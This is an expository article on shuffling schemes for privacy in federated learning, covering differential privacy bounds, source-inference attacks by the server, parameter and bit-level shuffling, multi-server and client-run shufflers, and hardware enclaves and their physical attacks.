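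In the noisy tests by Xu and colleagues, ε covers one training example, whereas the bound on linkage requires an ε₀ that covers everything a client holds. Each speaker had 256 training examples, all in the same personal style. In the worst case, the privacy loss for all of them together is 256 times as large, which turns an ε of 1.43 into 366. The noise reduced linkage almost to chance in some tests, but the stated privacy level did not guarantee this.

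### Many rounds

The e^(ε₀)/n limit applies to one attempt in one round, but training gives the server many attempts. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy*, study a similar build-up of evidence. In their setting, several institutions hold data about the same person, and each publishes a noisy output. An adversary can identify the person among n candidates once there are on the order of (log n)/ε² outputs. Raising the number of candidates from 10,000 to 100 million only doubles the number of outputs needed, while halving ε quadruples it.

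This is only an analogy for training rounds, because the adversary in it knows from the start which outputs concern the same person, and a shuffler is meant to hide that. But if the server links a client's updates, it too has a series of outputs about one person, and a large crowd then adds much less protection than strong noise does.

The rules for adding up privacy losses over many rounds already account for this. A valid shuffled privacy level for the whole run limits what anyone can infer from the permuted batches by any method, so it holds even if the server links updates, denoises them or tampers with the model. If a server initially considers two versions of a client's data equally likely, a total ε of 0.13, as in the earlier example with a million phones, limits its confidence in the right one to 53 per cent, ignoring δ. With a total ε of 2 the limit is 88 per cent, and with 16 there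 is no practical limit.

The limit is weaker for source inference. Moving a record from hospital A to hospital B changes the data of two clients, so the limit depends on 2ε. With a total ε of 2, the server could become up to 98 per cent sure which of the two hospitals holds the record.

### What differential privacy leaves open

DP limits what the server learns about a client's data, but the server can sometimes link updates without using the data. Suppose a client attached the same random number to each of its noisy updates. The number would reveal nothing about its patients, so the local guarantee would still hold, but the server could link every update. The amplification theorem rules this out by assuming that all clients use the same randomiser. In a real system, an unusual software version or privacy level could also make a client's updates linkable. The client could then rely only on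 its local privacy level, added up over all the rounds it joined.

A guarantee for single records also allows the server to learn what a hospital's patients have in common. If hospital A treats mostly cancer patients, its updates may show this whether or not any particular patient is included. The server can then guess that a cancer patient's record came from A, and may well be right. Preventing this would require a guarantee that covers all the hospital's records together, which needs much more noise.

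With ten hospitals, the limit on picking out an update is useful only if ε₀ is below 2.3 for each hospital's entire dataset. Athanasiou and colleagues consider noise impractical against source inference because adding enough to make the local models indistinguishable severely reduces accuracy, so they permute smaller pieces of each update instead.

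## Does scrambling single parameters protect better than scrambling whole updates?

A whole update is easy to recognise because all its parts reflect the same client's data. The shuffler can break this connection by splitting the updates into pieces and permuting the pieces at each position separately across clients. The pieces are the neural network's layers in layer-level shuffling and single parameters in parameter-level shuffling.

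Suppose clients A, B and C each send an update with four parameters, two for the model's first layer and two for its second. The brackets in the table mark the layers.

| Shuffling | First update received | Second update | Third update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 4) (2, 9) from A | (3, 5) (7, 0) from B | (8, 6) (3, 3) from C |
| Whole-update | (8, 6) (3, 3) | (1, 4) (2, 9) | (3, 5) (7, 0) |
| Layer-level | (8, 6) (2, 9) | (1, 4) (7, 0) | (3, 5) (3, 3) |
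| Parameter-level | (3, 4) (3, 9) | (8, 5) (2, 3) | (1, 6) (7, 0) |

With layer-level shuffling, the first shuffled update combines C's first layer with A's second. With parameter-level shuffling, its four values come from B, A, C and A. Every value keeps its position in the model, so the three updates always have 1, 3 and 8 in some order as their first parameter, and the averages of the four parameters are always 4, 5, 4 and 4. The shuffler has to draw a new order for every parameter, because using the same order throughout would only permute whole updates.

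*MixNN* (Boutet, Aalmoes and colleagues, 2021) proposed layer-level shuffling for federated learning. Its shuffler runs in a trusted execution environment, where it decrypts the updates, sorts their layers into separate lists and builds each new update by drawing one layer at random from each list. In one test, a malicious server tried to infer people's gender from updates trained on their phones' motion data. It was right about 94 per cent of the time without protection and about half the time with shuffled layers, no better than guessing. But the attack compared complete updates with reference models for men and women, so it was poorly suited to updates assembled from several people's layers.

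### Rebuilding only the last layer

Athanasiou and colleagues designed an attack that accounts for the shuffling. With ten clients and a five-layer network, the shuffled layers could form 100,000 models. The server avoids testing them all by averaging every layer except the last. It then attaches each of the ten last layers to these averages and tests the ten resulting models on its shadow dataset. The most accurate model probably contains the target's last layer. The researchers chose the last layer because it tends to contribute most to overfitting, so it strongly reflects what is particular to one client's data.

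On CIFAR-100, with ten clients and the same very uneven data split, source inference succeeded about 60 per cent of the time when the shuffler permuted layers, compared with 78 per cent when it permuted whole updates.

The attack on shuffled parameters starts from the average model. For each parameter in the last layer, the server tries every client's value while leaving everything else at the average, and records which value gives the best accuracy on the shadow dataset. It then combines these values into an estimate of the target's last layer. In the network that Athanasiou and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the last layer has 1,290 parameters, so the server needs 12,900 tests for ten clients.

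This works less well. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from about 50 per cent without shuffling to 28 per cent with parameter-level shuffling. The paper's appendix, which puts the second figure at 27 per cent, also gives results for servers with poorer shadow datasets:

| Shadow dataset | Whole updates | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% as large as the target's data | 45% | 42% | 27% |
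| 1% as large | 25% | 24% | 19% |
| 0.5% as large | 21% | 20% | 16% |
| 5% as large, images upside down | 26% | 25% | 19% |
| 5% as large, colours badly distorted | 18% | 16% | 12% |

Shuffling individual parameters gave the best protection in every row, while shuffling layers was hardly better than shuffling whole updates. The server's knowledge of the target, which a hospital can't control, affected protection at least as much as the size of the shuffled pieces.

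Parameter-level shuffling does not fix this weakness, because the server still receives every client's exact value for every parameter. Like any shuffling without noise, it also gives no differential privacy guarantee.

### Adding noise to each parameter

An earlier scheme, *LDP-FL* (Sun, Qian and Chen, 2020), combines parameter-level shuffling with noise. Each client sends every parameter in a separate message, labelled with the parameter's position in the model. The client waits a random time before sending each message and uses an anonymous channel such as Tor, so the clients do the mixing themselves.

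Before sending a parameter, the client replaces it with one of two fixed values, and the larger the true parameter, the more likely the client is to send the higher value. If the mixing works, the server learns only how many clients sent the higher value for each parameter, so the last-layer attack has no individual values to try.

Sun and colleagues report an accuracy of 96.24 per cent on MNIST with 100 clients and ε = 1, but this ε covers a single parameter. They argue that privacy losses do not accumulate across parameters because the server cannot link a client's messages, but the server can learn about a client without linking them. To test whether hospital A's data are x or x′, it can predict how each possibility would shift the count for every parameter and combine the evidence from all the counts. If each of 10,000 parameters has a local level of 1, the total local level is 10,000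 by simple addition.

*Encode, Shuffle, Analyze Privacy Revisited* (2020) describes a "privacy backstop" that caps the total privacy loss. The client randomises its data once, keeps the result, and sends several reports of it, each with further noise. Even a server that links all the reports can learn no more than the first randomised result contains. For a long update, however, that first step needs as much noise as any other form of local DP.

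### Breaking parameters into bits

Athanasiou and colleagues avoid adding noise by splitting updates into even smaller pieces. Their scheme encodes each parameter as bits, and the shuffler permutes the bits from all clients together. The steps below follow one parameter from two clients.

1. Each client limits the parameter to between −1 and 1, multiplies it by a power of ten and drops the remaining decimals. Suppose this gives the whole numbers 4 and 7.
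2. Each client divides its number by several moduli that share no common factor and keeps the remainders. With the moduli 3 and 5, the number 4 leaves remainders of 1 and 4, while 7 leaves 1 and 2.
3. Each client writes every remainder in unary, as that many ones followed by enough zeros to reach the length of the modulus. For modulus 3, both clients write 100. For modulus 5, they write 11110 and 11000.
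4. The shuffler pools the clients' bits for each modulus and permutes them. The server receives six bits with two ones for modulus 3, and ten bits with six ones for modulus 5.
5. The server counts the ones and divides each count by its modulus. The remainders are 2 for modulus 3 and 1 for modulus 5.
6. The server looks for a number below 3 × 5 = 15 that leaves these remainders. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that there is exactly one, and here it is 11, the sum of 4 and 7. The server then reverses the scaling and divides by the number of clients.

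The product of the moduli must be large enough for every possible sum, including negative ones. Ten clients that keep four decimal places could use 5, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 13, whose product is 360,360. Each client would send 53 bits per parameter, the sum of the moduli. Unary encoding without remainders would take up to 9,999 bits. Athanasiou and colleagues tried unary encoding with shuffling in 2024 and found it required too much communication.

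Dropping decimals lowers accuracy only slightly if enough places are kept. A text classifier reached 66.9 per cent accuracy with four decimal places, compared with 67.9 per cent in ordinary federated learning. With one decimal place, it reached only 3 per cent. Encoding is fast, taking 19 seconds for an image model with 11 million parameters. The scheme also defeated an early attack that reconstructs training images from gradients, even when each client trained on one image at a time, because the server had only a mixture of all the clients' gradients.

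### Does the server learn only the sum?

Athanasiou and colleagues conclude that the server learns only the sum for each parameter, which would reduce source inference to guessing. Readers can check this with two other numbers that add up to 11.

The numbers 5 and 6 leave remainders of 2 and 0 when divided by 3, so the server again counts two ones. They leave remainders of 0 and 1 when divided by 5, so it counts a single one, compared with six for 4 and 7. Six and one both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, so the server correctly finds the sum, 11, either way. But it also sees the count, so it can distinguish 4 and 7 from 5 and 6.

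Six pairs of whole numbers add up to 11. If the count is six, the pair must be 2 and 9, 3 and 8, or 4 and 7. If it is one, the pair must be 0 and 11, 1 and 10, or 5 and 6. Either way, the server can rule out half the pairs that the sum alone would allow.

In the paper's appendix, Athanasiou and colleagues correctly start their proof from the fact that shuffled bits reveal only how many of them are ones. For each modulus, the shuffled bits therefore carry the same information as the sum of the clients' remainders. They then treat these sums as revealing no more than the sum of the parameters does. That step is wrong, because the server can calculate the sum of the parameters from the sums of remainders, but not the reverse. Their argument that comparing several rounds would not help the server relies on the same step.

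The scheme therefore reveals more than a sum, and the paper does not prove that it reduces source inference to guessing. With ten clients, up to ten different counts can have the same remainder, so each modulus may reveal a little extra about every parameter, and a model can have millions of parameters. None of the paper's attacks uses these counts, so the reported success rate of 10 per cent doesn't rule out a better attack.

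Even so, the scheme probably protects clients much better than permuting whole parameters. Each count combines all the clients' values, so the server has no individual values to try in the last layer. The risk is greatest with two or three clients, because a count then leaves few possibilities for their values.

Plain unary encoding would close the gap, because the count would then be the sum. Splitting each value into random pieces, as Ishai and colleagues proposed, is more practical. *Differentially Private Summation with Multi-Message Shuffling* (2019) gives a security condition for such protocols. Whenever two sets of inputs have the same sum, the distributions of their shuffled messages must differ by at most 2^(−σ), on a scale from 0 to 1. The remainder scheme fails this condition because the inputs 4 and 7 and the inputs 5 and 6 both sum to 11, but their distributions differ by 1.

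According to *Improved Summation from Shuffling* (2019), 12 messages per client are enough for 10,000 clients to add 32-bit numbers at σ = 40, which allows a difference of less than one in a trillion. The formula in the other 2019 paper gives about 270 messages per client. Sending twelve 32-bit messages still takes 12 times as much data as sending the number itself.

Revealing only the sum would stop the server from comparing clients' models, but it would not protect every record. If only one record in the round turns a neuron on, the server can still recover that record by division, though it would not learn which hospital the record came from.

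### Mixing clients with similar noise

Parameter-level shuffling causes a problem when clients choose their own privacy levels. The server gives less noisy updates more weight, but a shuffled update contains values from many clients with different amounts of noise. IntraShuffler, the scheme of Riya and colleagues, solves this by mixing only similar clients:

1. The shuffler groups the clients in a round by their local privacy level.
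2. If a group is smaller than a set minimum, the shuffler merges it with a neighbouring group, preferring the one with the closest privacy level.
3. Within each group, it permutes every parameter separately.
4. It forwards the mixed updates with one privacy label for the group, and the server gives them all the same weight.

Clients in the same group must have equal weights so that the weighted sum does not depend on who sent which value. Merging groups makes the weights less accurate, since some clients receive a weight meant for a different amount of noise. If three hospitals had three different privacy levels, keeping them in separate groups would mean that no hospital's values were mixed with another's, but merging them into one group would remove the benefit of weighting.

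In the tests described earlier, where the server removed some of the noise and inferred a household's habits, IntraShuffler reduced the server's accuracy to 0.33, from 0.69 with ordinary shuffling. The clients with the weakest privacy gained most. For those with a local level above 4, accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.36. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33 if there were three equally common kinds of household, or 0.5 if there were only two, such as day-active and night-active.

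The size of the pieces again made a large difference. In a separate test on London households' electricity use, the server's accuracy was 0.62 when the shuffler permuted layers within each group and 0.28 when it permuted parameters. On unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data, the server still linked updates correctly 12 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent under ordinary shuffling. Guessing would succeed 5 per cent of the time if 20 clients took part, as in the main experiments.

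IntraShuffler barely affected the model's usefulness. On one forecasting task, its error was 0.393, compared with 0.392 for ordinary shuffling. Without the groups, the error rose to 0.518 because the noisiest clients' values received as much weight as the others'. The error was also higher without any shuffling, at 0.409. Permuting values cannot improve their average, and Riya and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger noise in the unshuffled version.

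### Too many combinations to search?

Riya and colleagues argue that the server cannot undo this kind of shuffling because there are too many possible combinations to test. If n clients each send d parameters, the server can assemble nᵈ different updates. With four clients and 10,000 parameters, that is about 10^6,021.

The last-layer attack chooses one parameter at a time instead of searching through these combinations, so it needs n · d tests, or 40,000 in this example. At one test per second, the speed that Riya and colleagues assume, that would take about 11 hours. The number of combinations would protect the clients only if a partly correct guess gave the server no useful information, but the CIFAR-10 results show that such guesses are often informative.

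Their other argument is stronger. They point out that the server in the last-layer attack needs a sample of data like the target's, while their own server has only general data from similar households. Their clients also add noise, which makes it harder to tell which of two values fits better. Both differences probably weaken the attack, but Riya and colleagues did not test it under these conditions. Clients also cannot check the assumption that the server lacks such a sample.

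Riya and colleagues do prove that each client keeps its local privacy level, but this holds whatever a shuffler does to the noisy updates, even if it does nothing. A client that chose a level of 8 therefore depends almost entirely on the shuffling for its privacy.

### A permutation that the clients keep secret

In another family of schemes, clients scramble their own updates without a shuffler. *Tazza* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2024) has the clients agree on a random seed that they keep from the server. Each client uses the seed to reorder the parameters within its own update. No values move between clients, and the server still knows who sent each update.

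If the secret order swaps the two weights in Hospital A's update of (8, 6, 2) from the first example, the server receives (6, 8, 2). Dividing by the bias gradient recovers the test results, 3 and 4, but the server does not know which test each belongs to. All the hospitals make the same swap, so the server can average their updates as usual and the hospitals can undo the swap in the new model.

The same idea works in larger networks because the order of the inputs and neurons is arbitrary. If R is a matrix that rearranges the rows of a weight matrix W, and the columns of the input X are rearranged to match, then

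(XRᵀ)(RW) = XW

Scrambling does not change the aggregated output. When Lee and colleagues ran a standard reconstruction attack on scrambled updates, the reconstructed handwritten digits were unrecognisable, and their average similarity to the originals fell from 47.1 to 5.0 decibels. The protection was weaker for heart recordings, where average similarity fell from 23.6 to 17.0 decibels.

Those tests did not include a server that first tries to work out the secret order. The clients send the server a few scrambled records so that it can check their models. Every record in a round is scrambled in the same order, so if one medical test usually gives results around 100 and another around 5, the server can tell them apart. If the server has the starting model and training changes that model only slightly, the server may also be able to match the scrambled parameters with the originals. The clients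 choose a new order in every round, but the server could still match each round with the one before.

Clients in Tazza have to trust one another instead of a shuffler. If a single client gives the server the seed, the server can unscramble everyone's updates and link each one to its sender. With a shuffler, a colluding client only reduces by one the number of clients that another update could have come from. Lee and colleagues use a consensus protocol to ensure that all clients receive the same seed even if some are malicious, but this cannot stop a client from passing the seed on. In their main tests, 25 of the 100 clients are malicious, and the scheme protects the other 75 only if none of the 25 shares the seed with the server. This risk may be acceptable for a few hospitals with a contract, but hardly for thousands of phones whose owners the operator does not know.

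### Which aggregation rules still work?

All forms of shuffling preserve the average, but some servers use other aggregation rules to limit the influence of faulty or malicious updates. Whether such a rule still works after shuffling depends on what it compares.

| The shuffler permutes | Average | Median of each parameter | Comparison of whole updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole updates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
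| Layers | Yes | Yes | Only within one layer |
| Parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bits | Yes | No | No |

Parameter-level shuffling leaves the median of each parameter unchanged because the server still has all the values for that parameter. In the first table, the median of the first parameter is 3 in every row. A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, is unchanged for the same reason.

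A median of whole updates does not work after parameter-level shuffling. The geometric median, for example, is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and the shuffling changes those distances. The same problem affects MultiKrum, which keeps the updates closest to one another, and FLTrust, which compares each update's direction with that of a trusted reference. One malicious client's values may also be spread over many of the updates the server receives, so discarding a suspicious update would remove mostly honest values. Rules that build up a client's reputation over several rounds have trouble even when the shuffler permutes whole updates because, as *RAIN* notes, they need to recognise the same client each time, which shuffling is meant to prevent.

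If parameters are broken into bits before shuffling, the server can use only aggregation rules based on sums. Athanasiou and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: clients form small groups without telling the server who is in each, the shuffler mixes bits only within a group, and the server takes the median of the group averages. With ten clients in pairs, this reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on MNIST, compared with about 98 per cent for an ordinary median. But if a client's partner colludes with the server, they can recover the client's model by subtracting the partner's values from the pair's sum.

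## Can the shuffler be built without one trusted party?

A single shuffler knows the whole permutation, so one dishonest employee or one court order can reveal which client sent each update. Instead, several servers can each contribute part of the permutation, the clients can mix the updates among themselves, or an isolated area of a processor can shuffle them without its owner seeing how. Each method replaces trust in one party with a different assumption, and most were designed for messages much shorter than a model update. An update to a model with a million 32-bit parameters is 4 MB, so 1,000 clients send 4 GB per round.

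### Chains of servers

In a mix network, each server removes a layer of encryption and permutes the batch. One honest server on each message's path is enough to hide the senders. In Damie and colleagues' comparison, this is also the most efficient method for long updates. A client uses slow public-key encryption only to agree on a key with each server. It then encrypts the update with a fast cipher, so the work grows in proportion to the update's length. With 1,000 clients and a million parameters, each server in the chain receives and forwards 4 GB per round.

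Any server in the chain can drop messages, and the aggregation server cannot distinguish a dropped update from one that a client never sent. The first server sees the clients' network addresses, so it can exclude a particular hospital. Trellis is the only mix network in the survey that guarantees complete delivery, and it needs a trusted party to set it up.

*Improving Utility and Security of the Shuffler-based Differential Privacy* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) mentions spot checks as a partial remedy. The aggregation server creates some client accounts and checks whether their messages arrive intact. If it plants ten accounts among 1,000 and a mix server drops a tenth of the messages at random, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one test message goes missing. The check does not protect a hospital that the first mix server singles out by its address, because that server leaves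 the test messages alone.

### Making each server prove its shuffle

In a verifiable shuffle, each server commits to a secret permutation before it starts, then uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that it applied that permutation.

Some of these proofs use the fact that numbers have the same product in any order. Suppose the messages are 4, 7 and 2. Subtracting each from 10 and multiplying the results gives 6 × 3 × 8 = 144. If the server replaces the 7 with a 6, the product becomes 6 × 4 × 8 = 192. The server learns the number to subtract from, here 10, only after it has fixed its output, because otherwise it could look for replacements that give the right product. It then proves that the input and output products match while all the messages remain encrypted.

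One honest server is enough for anonymity in most of these designs, and the proofs guarantee delivery even if every other server cheats. But the designs require a lot of computation. Damie and colleagues calculate that the work in classic verifiable shuffles grows with the cube of the message length, so an update twice as long takes eight times as much work. They advise against these shuffles for messages of more than about a kilobyte. The classic versions also handle at most tens of thousands of messages. Atom, a later design, shuffles a million messages in less than an hour, but its work also grows with the cube of the message length.

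The table summarises the main families among the 26 protocols in the survey. In a dining cryptographers (DC) network, the parties publish masked values, and the masks cancel out when the values are added. In multi-party computation, several servers compute on pieces of the data that look random to each of them.

| Kind of shuffler | Who must be honest | Guarantees delivery? | Suitability for long updates |
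|---|---|---|---|
| Mix network | One server on each path | No, except Trellis | Good |
| Verifiable shuffle | One server in most designs | Yes | Poor for the classic designs and Atom |
| DC network (Spectrum) | One of two servers | Yes | Good for small batches; server work grows with the square of the number of messages |
| Multi-party computation | More than half to more than three quarters of the servers; one for Clarion | Yes, except Clarion | Good with few clients |
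| Trusted execution environment | The hardware manufacturer | Yes | Good |

Two worked examples in the survey show how much the choice depends on the task. In the first, twelve hospitals collect up to 10,000 short survey answers. Damie and colleagues recommend a classic verifiable shuffle, partly because auditors can check the proofs afterwards. In the second, ten hospitals train a diagnostic model with updates of a few megabytes. A verifiable shuffle would be too slow here, so they recommend Blinder, a multi-party protocol that can use graphics processors.

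However, Blinder requires much more trust. It is secure only if fewer than a quarter of its servers are malicious, which for ten hospitals means at most two. A mix network of the same size keeps senders anonymous even if nine servers are malicious, but any malicious server can silently drop an update. Hospitals mainly concerned about patient privacy have reason to prefer the mix network, despite the recommendation.

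### Camel: three servers that check one another

*Camel* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2024) presents a multi-party shuffle designed specifically for federated learning. Three separate organisations each run one server. The design assumes that no two of them collude and that at most one deviates from the protocol.

A two-server shuffler relies on secret sharing. As in the protocol of Ishai and colleagues, each client splits every message into two random-looking pieces, called shares, and sends one to each server.

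Three permutations make up the final order. Servers 1 and 2 know the first, servers 1 and 3 the second, and servers 2 and 3 the third. The shuffle then works as follows:

1. Servers 1 and 2 both put their shares in the order of the first permutation.
2. Server 2 subtracts a random mask from each of its shares and sends the results to server 1.
3. Server 1 adds its own shares, which gives it the messages hidden under the masks. It applies the second permutation, subtracts masks of its own and sends the list to server 2.
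4. Server 2 applies the third permutation and adds a list of corrections. Server 3, which knows the masks but never sees the messages, prepared this list in advance.
5. Server 2 keeps the result as its new shares, and server 1 takes a list of random numbers as its own. The corrections ensure that the two lists add up to the original messages in their new order.

In Camel, no single server knows all three permutations, but any two servers together do. Camel therefore fails if two of its three servers collude, whereas a chain of three mix servers would still hide the senders. However, Camel detects tampering, which an ordinary mix network does not.

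To make this possible, each client attaches a tag to its message, a checksum computed with a secret key. After the shuffle, the servers check all the tags at once, without seeing the messages. An earlier protocol, Clarion, had such a check, but other researchers found a way around it. A malicious server adds an error to one client's message before the shuffle, guesses where that message will end up, and subtracts the error at that position afterward. If the guess is right, the check passes and the server learns where the client's message went. With 400 messages, the guess has a 1 in 400 chance of being right.

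Camel adds a check after each of the two transfers between servers 1 and 2. The server that received the list runs the check with server 3, so the sender cannot remove its error in time. Servers 1 and 2 also calculate the new model separately and compare the results. If any check fails, the honest servers stop the round. This protects the clients, but it also lets one malicious server block training indefinitely.

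### Shrinking the update before the shuffle

Sharing and shuffling entire gradients in this way would take a lot of bandwidth and time. In a test with a 199,210-parameter network, Xu and colleagues measured 34 GB of traffic and 49 minutes of running time for one round with 3,200 gradients. The traffic was about 14 times the size of the gradients.

Camel avoids this by having clients send much less data. For each record it uses, a client limits the gradient's length and generates a random direction from a 128-bit seed. It then checks whether this direction points roughly the same way as the gradient or the opposite way, and randomises the answer as in the earlier yes/no example. At a local privacy level of 1.9, the answer is truthful 87 per cent of the time. The client sends the seed and the answer, 129 bits in total, and the servers regenerate the direction from the seed after the shuffle.

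With this compression, the same round took 1.7 MB of traffic and 1.8 seconds. The traffic no longer depends on the number of parameters, but the noise still grows with it. One random direction contains very little information about a gradient with thousands of components, so the servers have to scale it up to get the right average. For the 9,594-parameter network that Camel used for handwritten digits, the formula gives a regenerated gradient 166 times as long as the longest one the client may send. Averaging 12,800 of them still leaves noise about one and a half times that maximum. With a million parameters, a round would need nearly three million gradients to make the noise as small as the maximum.

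The table gives Camel's accuracy when each round uses 3,200 gradients from 100 clients. Without privacy protection, the same networks reach 99 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 89 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

| Rounds | MNIST accuracy | Total ε | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 81.2% | 5.84 | 64.0% | 7.23 |
| 1,000 | 84.4% | 9.56 | 72.8% | 12.02 |
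| 2,000 | 85.2% | 15.92 | 76.4% | 20.41 |

At ε = 10, Camel's accuracy on MNIST was 84.83 per cent, compared with 78.69 per cent for the earlier scheme of Girgis and colleagues, which has looser privacy accounting. But all these privacy levels are weak. At ε = 9.56, one record can make an outcome about 14,000 times as likely, and the guarantee covers single records, not all of a client's data.

The totals may also be too favourable. The main theorem converts each round's ε using a rule for guarantees with no δ, but shuffling lowers ε only if δ is above zero. The stated guarantee is therefore stronger than the proof supports unless the accounting adds back every round's δ.

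### PEOS: hiding and seeking

PEOS, an earlier multi-server design by Wang, Ding and colleagues, counts how many people hold each value on a list. Each client adds noise to its value and splits the result into one share for each shuffler. The client encrypts one share with the aggregation server's public key, so the shufflers cannot read the value without that server, even if they all collude. The encryption lets the shufflers add numbers to that share without decrypting it.

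In each round, a bare majority of the shufflers then act as hiders and the rest as seekers. The seekers give their shares to the hiders, who permute all the shares in an order only they know and then split the results again among all the shufflers. This repeats until every possible group of hiders has had a turn. If the dishonest shufflers are a minority, they are all seekers in at least one round, so they never learn that round's permutation.

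Three shufflers need three rounds, and seven need 35. For a million clients with 64-bit reports, each shuffler sent 430 MB when there were three shufflers and 3.3 GB when there were seven. The shufflers' computation took less than a second in both cases. If the server controls more than half of the shufflers, clients have only their local level of privacy.

PEOS also has the shufflers add fake reports, which protect a client even if every other client colludes with the server. Each shuffler contributes a random share to every fake report, so one honest shuffler is enough to make them random. In a simple chain, by contrast, a dishonest server could invent reports that favour a particular result.

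Wang and colleagues did not design PEOS for model training, and the amount of data its shufflers must send would make it a poor fit. If 1,000 clients each sent a million parameters, the shufflers would handle a billion values per round. At the rate measured for three shufflers, each would send about 430 GB, compared with 4 GB for a mix server.

### Can the clients do the mixing?

Clients can also shuffle the reports themselves instead of relying on servers to do it. In *Network Shuffling* (Liew, Kato and colleagues, 2022), each client adds noise to its report, encrypts it for the server and sends it to a randomly chosen neighbour, such as a contact in a messaging app. In each later round, every client forwards the reports it holds to random neighbours. After enough rounds, a report could be almost anywhere in the network, and whoever holds it sends it to the server. The server sees who delivered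 a report but can infer very little about who wrote it.

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of clients and is higher in a poorly connected network. The spectral gap, a number between 0 and 1, measures how quickly a random walk spreads through the network. With 10,000 clients and a gap of 0.5, a report needs about 18 rounds. If each report were an update with a million parameters, an average client would forward about 18 of them and upload about 74 MB, compared with 4 MB in ordinary federated learning.

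The privacy gain is smaller than with a central shuffler. Leaving aside constants and δ, ε scales as e^(1.5ε₀)/√n, whereas the best bound for a central shuffler scales as e^(0.5ε₀)/√n. The first is larger by a factor of e^ε₀, which is about 2.7 when ε₀ = 1 and 55 when ε₀ = 4.

In one version, each client sends the server only one report at the end, which improves privacy. Clients that hold several reports choose one at random, and those that hold none send a dummy. If each report is equally likely to end up with any client, about 37 per cent of clients hold none, and the same share of updates is lost. This may be acceptable for a survey, but in training it wastes the work clients did to compute those updates.

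Liew and colleagues assume that clients follow the protocol and do not collude, and that nobody analyses the traffic. The last assumption is hard to accept in their own example, a messaging app. End-to-end encryption hides the contents of messages, but the company that runs the app relays every message and can see who sends to whom and when. If that company also collects the reports, it may be able to follow a report from client to client, which would leave each client with only its local privacy level.

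*ERIS* (Fenoglio, Polverino and colleagues, 2026) divides the server's work, rather than the shuffler's, among the clients. Each client cuts its update into non-overlapping pieces, called shards, and sends each shard to a different client that acts as an aggregator. Each aggregator averages the shards it receives and returns its part of the new model. The clients then put the parts together. The result is exactly the model a central server would have computed, with no added noise.

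This requires little communication. If ten hospitals all act as aggregators, each sends nine tenths of its update to the others and receives a tenth of each of their updates. With a million parameters, each hospital sends and receives 3.6 MB, plus the same again to distribute the new model. Fenoglio and colleagues keep each aggregator's shard assignment fixed so that no aggregator sees more and more of the model during training.

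However, ERIS doesn't hide who sent each shard, and even a small shard can reveal a lot. Suppose hospital A's update of (8, 6, 2) from the first example is split between two aggregators, and one gets the first weight gradient, 8, and the bias gradient, 2. It can divide 8 by 2 to learn that the patient's first test result was 4. Fenoglio and colleagues prove that the fraction of the update an aggregator sees limits the information it can gain, but that fraction may still contain something sensitive. If all the aggregators collude, they have every complete update with its sender's name. A mix network prevents this if at least one of its servers is honest.

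### Shuffling inside a processor

A shuffler that relies on secure hardware needs only one server. In Prochlo, the shuffler runs in an enclave, a trusted execution environment built into an Intel processor. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so the machine's owner cannot read the messages or change the program.

Clients also need to know that they are dealing with a real enclave, which they can verify through remote attestation. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program in the enclave and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The client compares the fingerprint with that of the published program and checks the signature. The client encrypts its update for that enclave only if both checks pass.

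Even when the memory is encrypted, the owner may still be able to observe which parts of it the program uses. If the enclave reads a message from position 17 and writes it to position 402, the owner learns where that message went without decrypting anything. A shuffler must therefore be oblivious, meaning its memory access pattern must not depend on the permutation or the data.

One way to do this is to give each message a secret random number and sort the messages by these numbers in a fixed series of steps. In each step, the enclave reads the messages at two positions that the program sets in advance, swaps them or leaves them in place, then re-encrypts both and writes them back. The owner can't tell whether the messages were swapped. A classic method of this kind takes 28,160 steps for 1,024 messages. With updates of 4 MB, the enclave would read about 225 GB in total, which is a lot for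 permuting 4 GB but feasible for one server.

Prochlo uses a faster method whose work grows only in proportion to the number of messages. But Damie and colleagues report that later researchers considered it insecure against newer side-channel attacks, which exploit traces such as memory access patterns. Newer oblivious shufflers such as ORShuffle do more work per message to avoid this problem.

*Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (June 2026) puts the shuffler in an enclave. This design must hide the number of dummies the shuffler adds as well as the shuffled order, because someone who could count the dummies by watching the memory could subtract them from the result.

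### What physical attacks do to the assumption

In autumn 2025, researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks that defeat enclaves on Intel processors. Two of them also affect AMD processors. All three require physical access to the machine. The attacker places a small, inexpensive device between the processor and its memory that can record or redirect the encrypted data. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on an older type of memory, and TEE.fail worked on the current type.

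The most serious consequence is that an attacker who extracts the attestation signing key can make an ordinary program look like a genuine enclave. Clients would find the signature valid, have no way to notice the deception, and send their updates to a program that the attacker can read.

Intel and AMD don't design their enclaves to withstand physical attacks of this kind. This matters a great deal for a shuffler because the machine's owner, whom the enclave is supposed to keep out, has the easiest physical access. An enclave still hinders a remote intruder or an employee without access to the data centre. But clients who distrust the company that runs the shuffler now have to trust whoever guards the hardware, as well as its manufacturer. They would be safer if an independent data centre housed the machine, but that would bring back the third party the enclave was supposed to replace.

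For the clients, a broken enclave is as bad as a shuffler that colludes with the server, and only the noise they added themselves still protects them.

### What is in use

The shuffling systems that companies have published mainly collect statistics. Google described Prochlo in 2017 and has also released the code of Cobalt, which follows the same plan of encoding, shuffling and analysing to collect usage data from devices running its Fuchsia operating system. Brave developed STAR for analytics in its web browser. In STAR, reports pass through a proxy that hides users' network addresses, and the server can decrypt a value only if enough users have reported it.

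These tasks suit a shuffler much better than training does. A report may be one answer from a short list, so it takes little bandwidth to send and many other users give the same answer, whereas a training update is millions of times longer and practically unique.

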